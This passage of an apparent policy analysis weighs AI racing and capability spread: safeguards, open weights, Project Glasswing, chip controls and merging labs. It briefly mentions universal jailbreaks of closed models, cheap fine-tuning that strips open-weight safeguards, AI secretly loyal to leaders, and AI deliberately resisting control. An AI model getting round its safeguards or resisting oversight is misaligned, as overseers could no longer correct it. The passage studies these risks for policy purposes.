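- Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

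Aschenbrenner could accept much of the first point, since he also considers a close race dangerous. He and his critics disagree about whether a country can turn a close race into a long lead without first going through a dangerous period. Trying to pull ahead gives the rival a reason to hurry, steal or sabotage, and the leader cannot know in advance that the attempt will succeed. The second point weakens both the case for racing and the case for fearing a rival's victory, but it depends on whether nuclear weapons would still deter a state with far better AI.

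The third point is the hardest to defend on the evidence so far. The talks in autumn 2026 produced a hotline and some general statements, whereas a government can try to keep a lead without anyone else's agreement. But the talks took place before either government had seriously tried to negotiate a limit, so they are weak evidence about whether a limit is achievable.

Amodei wants both to slow down and to stay ahead of China. If China is three months behind and does not slow down, American companies can slow down only a little before losing their lead. Waiting 90 days before using each new model would set them back about 45 days per generation if each model doubled the speed of research, so two generations would use up the lead. The loss could be smaller, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Before setting a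 unilateral speed limit, an American government would therefore find it especially useful to know how much of China's progress depends on this copying.

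## Policies against the spread of dangerous capabilities

Limiting how fast frontier developers advance would not affect a model that people have already downloaded. Policy writers propose two main strategies for dealing with the spread of dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation means trying to keep a capability away from people who would misuse it. Adaptation means trying to limit the harm these people can do, on the assumption that they will eventually get it.

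### Securing chips, weights and models

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are, as governments do with enriched uranium, and stopping smugglers from supplying rogue actors.
- Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks.
- AI security means preventing a model's users from doing serious harm with it.

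Some analysts do not expect companies to keep out a superpower's best spies, which could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American laboratories. They aim to prevent theft by well-funded terrorists and leaks of model weights by employees acting on principle. In their view, publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival state, because publication also gives it to terrorists. They therefore want an international "red line" against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

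For models that stay closed, they recommend several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filters check what goes in and comes out. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on a weapon. Identity checks let verified virologists ask questions that anonymous customers cannot, and monitoring catches people who repeatedly try to misuse the model. Each layer misses some attempts, but if five independent layers each stopped half of the attempts that reached them, only about 3 percent would get through. An attacker who found one trick that worked on several layers would succeed more often.

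Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to test these safeguards, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They prefer legal liability to licensing. A developer whose model helped someone cause a disaster would be presumed partly responsible, which would give it a reason to keep improving its safeguards as methods change.

### Safeguards after publication

Publishing the weights immediately removes most of these layers. Filters, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so someone with a downloaded copy can run the model without them. Only refusal training and circuit breakers come with the model. In the example above, relying on those two alone would raise the share of successful attempts from 3 to 25 percent.

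Even small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards that remain in an open-weight model by training it further, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). People can also get round a closed model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. But the developer of a closed model can fix such faults once it learns of them.

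Some developers release open-weight models with weak safeguards or none. The US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The French company Mistral has released some weights without safeguards so that users can design their own.

Researchers are looking for protections that would survive further training. One method simulates an attacker retraining the model and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Both can stop simple attacks, but other researchers have often defeated them by changing the training settings or using more data.

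Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising than training a model to refuse. An attacker must then add the missing knowledge, which is harder than getting the model to stop refusing. Experiments on fairly small models suggest that this protection lasts longer and does little harm to unrelated abilities. But an attacker can still give the model the missing documents or let it search for them, and a more capable model may work out the missing facts from general biology. The method is also less suited to preventing hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

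Filtering also limits what legitimate users can do with a model. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a model with no knowledge of virology would be less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease.

### Legal limits on publishing weights

The United States had no general ban on open-weight models in October 2026. It also had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including support for American alternatives and bans on government purchases.

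The Trump administration had considered going further, according to Masnick (2026), and much of the industry objected. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature restrictions by early August. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Each company has a commercial interest in the outcome, so the signatures are poor evidence about how dangerous open-weight models are.

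An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. The encryption code that judges protected in the 1990s was text that programmers wrote and could read, whereas weights are numbers produced by training.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. Developers of models above that threshold must assess and reduce serious risks, but they may still publish the weights under the Act. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 trillion trillion operations. The European Commission can individually designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but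 a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese policy matters more than either of these. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI developers to embrace openness, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

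Chinese developers have also shown some restraint. In August, Z.ai said it would wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but two weeks is too short for most other defences.

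### The case for open weights

A ban on publishing weights would also have drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues write that publishing weights encourages innovation, lets outsiders examine models, and keeps a few companies from controlling the market and making all the decisions. AISI adds that some AI safety research depends on open weights. For example, researchers usually can't change a model's internal workings through a company's chat service. Customers also benefit from competition, since Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than the leading closed ones and easier to customise.

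Open weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated. One incident cannot settle the question, but it shows that a rule against publishing strong hacking models would also deprive some defenders of them.

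These benefits are a stronger argument against a general ban than against the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records on its own computers doesn't need a model with an expert's knowledge of viruses. But general-purpose models tend to gain both abilities together, so the red line would work best if developers could leave the dangerous knowledge out.

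A ban on open-weight models above a certain capability may also come too late. OpenAI's closed o3 model, released in April 2025, outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions. If open-weight models were ten months behind on that test, they reached the same level in early 2026. A ban defined by that score would then forbid models people have already downloaded. A higher threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through real laboratory work, might still leave time to act.

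### Using the delay to prepare

Toner argues that nonproliferation cannot work indefinitely, because as a given AI capability became cheaper, a government would need ever more intrusive powers to keep everyone from acquiring it. For example, training a model on the scale of Grok 4 in 100 days takes about 146,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the computation needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, about 600 chips would be enough after five years, and two or three after ten. To control so few chips, inspectors would have to search homes and offices.

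The history of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, supports her point. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing power. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 required, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare. Against hacking, they could train the operators of power and water systems, encourage companies to build the newest AI into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for genetic material, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and invest in treatments that work against many germs. She offers these as examples, since she is not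 an expert in either field.

A society has more time to prepare for a dangerous capability if it forecasts the capability earlier or delays its spread. It can delay the spread, for instance, by keeping new frontier models closed for a time. Toner therefore accepts some nonproliferation, provided that it is temporary and targeted.

Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than her criticism suggests. She thinks they want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but they write in the expert version of their strategy that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile equipment. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, because their detailed proposals concern chips, weights and safeguards, with only a sentence or two on how to use that time.

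Toner limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than people. She accepts that it may fail even for misuse if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. A buffer can also end without warning. If someone discovered a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking, everyone who had downloaded one could use the technique immediately.

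### Where adaptation can reduce harm

Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case in more general terms. They describe a chain in which developers create an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation works on the first two links. Adaptation works on the other three:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by improving the chance of catching attackers.
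- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to protect a power company's network.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example by keeping spare equipment and plans for quick repairs.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence halved their success rate, and remedy halved the damage from each success, expected damage would fall by seven-eighths. But remedy may achieve little against a germ that spreads around the world, so nearly all the reduction in damage would have to come from avoidance and defence.

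Bernardi and colleagues compare the distinction to climate policy, where some measures reduce emissions and others help people live with a warmer climate. They also differ from Toner on loss of control. They think adaptation could help if, for example, a society gradually handed important decisions to AI systems. A gradual loss of control gives people time to notice and respond, but an AI system that deliberately resisted control might not, which is why Toner is less hopeful.

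### The cost of extraordinary powers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify extraordinary government controls. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets undemonstrated harms, restricts people who would not commit those harms, and bypasses the normal legislative process.

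By this standard, an executive order banning all open-weight models would be extraordinary in all three ways. A law against publishing expert-level virology models would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third. Asking companies to let the government test models before release is fairly ordinary, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests could help defenders prepare.

Their main worry is that milder controls would lead to harsher ones. Since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict them, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. New technologies would create demands for similar powers, which could become permanent. Governments have sometimes held back. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have criminalised publishing any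 bomb-making instructions online. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, depends on many separate defences and helps against attacks from any source. For example, better screening of orders for genetic material would stop terrorists whether or not they had used AI.

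Supporters of resilience admit that governments have neglected it. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities to improve their defences. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier. This is a serious weakness in the case for resilience, because defences only work if someone builds them. A supporter of nonproliferation could therefore argue that a brittle control is better than a resilient system that does not exist. That argument is strongest if the control delays the spread of dangerous capabilities and people use the time to improve their defences.

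### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview combined the two strategies. In April 2026 the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

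The buffer lasted roughly five to seven months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, thinks GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level, and Z.ai planned to publish its weights at the end of August. Barry rates GLM-5.3 slightly lower, level with the closed models of early 2026. By 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's tests as the later Claude Mythos 5.

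Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software, which much of the internet relies on. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
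| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By the time similar models were available to download, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws and under 2 percent of the candidates, and the number waiting for a patch had tripled. At the average rate between May and November, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports already waiting.

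These figures make the result look somewhat worse than it was. Many of the candidates are minor, and some are not flaws. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's count can omit such repairs. By May, maintainers had already patched a slightly larger share of the more serious flaws, 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with Anthropic's own figure of 629. Only 15 of the 217 fixes had appeared since September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check its count against the ledger. Even by Anthropic's figure, most of the known flaws remained unfixed.

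### Why repairs took so long

The main delays were now in confirming and fixing flaws, not in finding them. By November, outside security firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws before Anthropic reported them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Maintainers then had to write and test a repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks and says some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

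Anthropic sent the other 3,225 flaws straight to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This left the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 such reports. They rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed nine. The security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers did not intend to fix.

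Organisations that employed staff to repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The buffer was long enough for organisations with money, engineers and control over their software. Volunteer projects would probably have benefited more from extra people to check and repair flaws than from a better model for finding them.

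A patch also protects only users who install it. It can give attackers clues about the flaw that remains in unpatched systems, as the published Firefox fixes did for GLM 5.3.

### Did the spread of Mythos-level hacking cause a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became available, Lambert wrote that little had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April.

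A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October", and there were more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expects an expensive period in which the software industry learns to work differently. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

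One quiet month was weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a theft for months. October's events are also weak evidence against open weights. Many were discoveries of flaws rather than attacks, and defenders with closed models may have made some of those discoveries. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with discovering. Most of the others may have been of little use to attackers, been repaired in time, or been exploited without anyone noticing.

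It is also unclear how much worse a release in April would have been. Attackers would have had the model while nearly all the flaws it could find were unfixed. By autumn, Mozilla and other well-staffed organisations had fixed many of theirs, so the delay probably helped, even though most open-source flaws remained.

### Why biology needs a longer buffer

Software is a fairly easy case for adaptation. Developers can write a patch in weeks, send it to millions of computers at almost no cost and correct it if it fails. Defences against a new disease take longer. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and they drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and vaccine technology. Even so, the first to complete large trials won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Manufacturers then needed many more months to supply most of the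 world.

Screening orders for genetic material does not require a scientific breakthrough, but nearly every supplier has to take part, because an attacker needs only one that does not check. Governments can also change their screening policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Toner cites as a model, included screening rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and that May told officials to revise or replace the screening framework.

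AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking in July 2026. If biological skills spread as quickly, that would be too short for most of this work. The case for temporarily keeping weights closed is therefore stronger for biology than for software. A delay also gives attackers more time, but defences against many germs at once, such as a stockpile of good masks or a broad antiviral drug, stay useful whichever germ they choose. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected closed, well-guarded models and compulsory screening to work well together.

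In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological threat, AI that helps novices make known germs. The laboratory trial that summer found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected, which suggests defenders had more time than she feared. But by December 2026 the models tested in the trial were more than a year out of date, and building the defences she listed would have taken much of that time.

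## Measures that affect both dangers

Policies meant to reduce racing can also affect how quickly dangerous capabilities spread, and vice versa. Sometimes a measure reduces one danger and increases the other. For example, a lab that publishes its discoveries gives up the head start that developers race to gain, but it also makes those discoveries available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

### Publishing all capability research

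Gan's model of competing labs provides a theoretical case for openness. If every lab immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, all the labs would work from the same frontier. Proposition 3 of the paper is that they would then slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

One reason is that extra research doesn't improve a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize when every lab has the same findings. All N labs then reach the most advanced AI together, and each has a 1/N chance of the prize whatever it does.

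The other reason is that each lab now takes all the danger into account. When labs keep their findings private, a lab can arrive a month earlier by speeding up only its own frontier, which adds V/N to the danger, where V is the hazard that a month of delay removes. With a shared frontier, it can arrive a month earlier only by bringing every lab forward a month, which adds the full V. Labs therefore stop speeding up when V falls to r, the monthly discount rate, as they do under the common rule.

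With Gan's inputs for three labs, capability research would fall to the common rule's 0.06 percent of computing power. The condition fixes only the average, so the result would be the same if one lab used 0.18 percent for capability research and the other two used none.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it waits, and with Gan's inputs a three-month head start raises its odds of beating a rival by about 25 percent. Research that a lab never publishes gives it another reason to hurry. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read the findings. A Chinese lab that read everything American labs published, and published nothing itself, would have their findings as well as its own. American labs could instead share findings only with one another, but thousands of employees at several companies would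 then have to keep the same secrets.

The model leaves out small actors too. By Gan's formula, a lab at the slower pace would do so little capability research that an outsider with one 1,700th of its computing power could advance equally fast by using all of it for research. Many companies have that much computing power. A common rule has the same weakness, but under it the outsider would first have to discover or steal what the labs already knew.

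If no outsider broke away, publishing everything could delay small actors' access. Gan's formula implies that an ability racing labs reach in month 10 would appear in about month 55 at the slower pace. If open-weight models trail the racing labs by four months, small actors get the ability in month 14. With full publication they would get it in month 55 or later, since they would still have to pay for training. But defenders would have no period of exclusive access like the one the organisations in Project Glasswing had.

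No group of leading labs has tried this. The labs probably would not voluntarily return even to the openness that Bergal described in 2020, because the first lab to publish would lose its lead if the others did not follow.

### Merging the leading developers

Domestic racing would also weaken if there were only one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western governments combined their leading projects.

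In Gan's main model, a single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the danger it creates, so it behaves as labs do under a common rule. But a merger of Western labs would not include China's developers. If there are three American labs and one Chinese lab, merging the American ones reduces the number of labs from four to two and lowers the risk in Gan's calculations from 81 to 53 percent. The real drop could be smaller, because two governments might care more about beating each other than two companies do.

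Forethought doubts that even the domestic benefit would be large. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate projects without merging them. A merger would also remove some of the ways competition improves safety. For instance, companies examine their competitors' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Merging several American developers could either ease or worsen the rivalry with China. Combining their computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and it could later give up some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. However, China might respond by merging its own developers. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause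 when a pause mattered most.

A merger would also change the risk of theft. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and more help from government security agencies, but it would attract heavier and earlier attacks. Forethought thinks the merger is more likely to keep model weights from small actors than from China, which has the skill for a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive. A merger would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing open-weight models.

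Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it could concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who could recognise and expose wrongdoing at another, and each has to sell good models to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders, or officials close to it, could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer independent experts would be able to detect this. The project would also work more closely with the president, which would increase the risk of a coup.

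A government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could limit the project's legal powers. Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, whereas a company that stops selling to customers loses money. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, but calls this very uncertain.

Experts in the 2025 Delphi survey gave concentration of power and competition between developers similar chances of causing a catastrophe. By their estimates, reducing one danger while increasing the other by a similar amount would have no clear benefit.

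### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Toner calls such controls "useless" for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting who can develop the most advanced AI at a given time than to keeping a fixed level of capability from spreading.

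Export controls on chips have also had large gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not give officials the means to do any of this. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

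A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close the rental gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains its two main requirements:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
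- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

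The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The table shows what those chips could do at 40 percent of their peak speed:

| Task | What about 760 H100s could do |
|---|---|
| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 | Finish in about 53 years |
| Train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 | Finish in about 7 months |
| Run GLM-5.2 | Run about 75 copies at once |

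The rule makes it much harder for a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for a frontier model. It does less to stop the company from matching an open-weight model from early 2026, particularly if the company can rent from several unconnected data centres. It does almost nothing to stop a criminal who does not work for a Chinese company and needs ten chips to run a downloaded model.

### The rule's expected effect on Chinese labs

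According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The sources also said that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. They may have an interest in how people see the rule, and they made these forecasts when it had been in force for only a week.

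If the forecasts are right, the rule would also delay small actors, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. If every Moonshot release came two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the company's newest model would be five months behind on average with releases every six months, and eight months behind with releases once a year. Defenders would gain about three months, but only for new capabilities, and only if no other developer published an equally good model in the meantime.

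Controls may also encourage developers to get more from fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American restrictions. An article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be efficient. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

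If Chinese developers publish such methods, dangerous capabilities become cheaper for everyone, including small actors. But it is hard to know how much of this efficiency the controls caused, because developers with plenty of chips also want to save money. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that a shortage of chips still hinders developers.

### Do chip controls sharpen the rivalry?

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the November rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to hold China back permanently, they have more reason to build their own chips and to race. Rendall and colleagues observed in October that the two countries did not yet have the level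 of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, but the November rule moved them somewhat closer to it.

There is still little evidence of a stronger rivalry. The US government issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, but he and Xi Jinping still discussed AI in Shenzhen. No one can tell whether they would have agreed on more without it. The US government had also loosened its controls in January, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

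Concern for good relations can in turn weaken the controls. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chips for Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

A government could use chip controls as a bargaining tool. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which China could have restrictions loosened if it gave verifiable assurances. This would tie the controls to a limit on racing, whereas controls that China can do nothing to lift give it no reason to slow down. The proposal depends on inspections that neither government has accepted.

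### Protecting weights and research secrets

Good security at the leading labs keeps both rival states and small actors from stealing the newest models. It also makes a lead more dependable, so the leader has less reason to keep rushing.

The best evidence that such protection works concerns distillation. One of The Business Times' sources said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming more effective. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, so these safeguards probably also delay the next model that small actors can download.

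Governments can treat model weights as an export, but this is a crude tool. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere. The company could not quickly separate users by nationality, especially foreigners working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone. Defenders who relied on the models lost access, as did possible attackers. A November rule deleted a general export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created but the government never enforced.

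Security can also make racing more attractive. If rivals can't copy a new discovery, a head start lasts longer and is worth more. In Gan's main example, doubling the effect of a head start on a lab's odds raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, while halving it reduces the risk to 49 percent. Gan did not run these cases to study theft, but they show why a lab might race harder if its discoveries could not leak. Nobody has measured how much security changes the value of a head start.

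Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction" and that too few researchers can now examine the most capable systems. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected that they would not know when this happened, and the company reversed the policy. A hidden safeguard against distillation could also spoil an outside safety test without the tester noticing.

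Konwinski proposes a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he does not expect it to match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would give independent scientists more to study. However, small actors could also copy more if it published everything, and it could become another competitor if it came close to the leading labs.

Labs can resolve part of this conflict by hiding the weights and training details that a thief would need, while disclosing how capable a model is and how well they control it. A regulator, or a rival deciding whether to slow down, mostly needs the latter information. Evaluators can report it without releasing the weights, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. However, evaluators need deep access, and each person with access is another possible source of a leak.

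### US–China cooperation against small actors

Rival governments can share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals even while they compete. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and several participants have written about this possibility. Chan makes three proposals:

- The two countries agree on common guidelines for what AI models should refuse to do, including help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
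- They exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as the prompts they used and their likely aims.
- They set up hotlines for a crisis. A terrorist group might attack one country and make it look as though the other was responsible, and officials would need a way to clear this up quickly.

The hotline of September 2026 partly implements the third proposal. Chan's second proposal has some precedent, since the United States and China have cooperated to a limited extent against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking.

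The other participants support the proposals but doubt that they would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings notes that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which need large, distinctive facilities. He thinks the measures would work only if the major powers had a shared purpose and did not use the same technologies against each other. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", because attackers could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Zheng wants the two governments to extend any agreement through the United Nations. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result.

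Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, thinks cooperation is possible if it starts with small steps on specific dangers. Qi also warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries. This complicates Chan's first proposal. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so common guidelines would have to cover what developers may publish to keep the most dangerous abilities from small actors. China's developers have more to lose from such a rule.

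Exchanging information would be difficult too. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group for the espionage campaign of 2025, so an American official who told Chinese officials how investigators had detected it might be helping the government that backed the attackers. The governments could start with cases that neither is likely to have sponsored, such as attempts to make biological weapons.

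Zheng argues that this kind of cooperation is easier than arms control because neither country has to restrain its own AI development. For the same reason, it would do little to slow a race directly. It might still build working relationships that officials could later use to negotiate a limit. A hotline could also prevent a terrorist attack from starting a war.

### Likely effects of each measure

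In this table, "evidence" means measurements, events or reports from people involved, and "argument" includes mathematical models.

| Measure | Likely effect on racing | Likely effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing all capability research | Slows it if every lab takes part, but a foreign lab that only reads could undo this (argument) | Removes the delay between the labs and everyone else (argument), as published weights already do for finished models (evidence) |
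| One Western project | Reduces it at home, with an unclear effect on rivalry with China (argument) | Makes theft harder for small actors, but gives states a more valuable target (argument) |
| Chip export controls | Slow Chinese labs (early evidence, mostly forecasts from unnamed sources) and may sharpen rivalry (argument) | Do little about capabilities that are already cheap (evidence), but may delay new open-weight models (argument) |
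| Protecting weights and research secrets | Slows followers (some evidence from distillation), but may make a head start more valuable (argument) | Slows it until another developer publishes a similar model (some evidence from distillation) |
| US–China cooperation against small actors | Has little direct effect, though a hotline could make an accidental war less likely (argument) | Slows it somewhat, if the rules also cover open-weight models (argument) |
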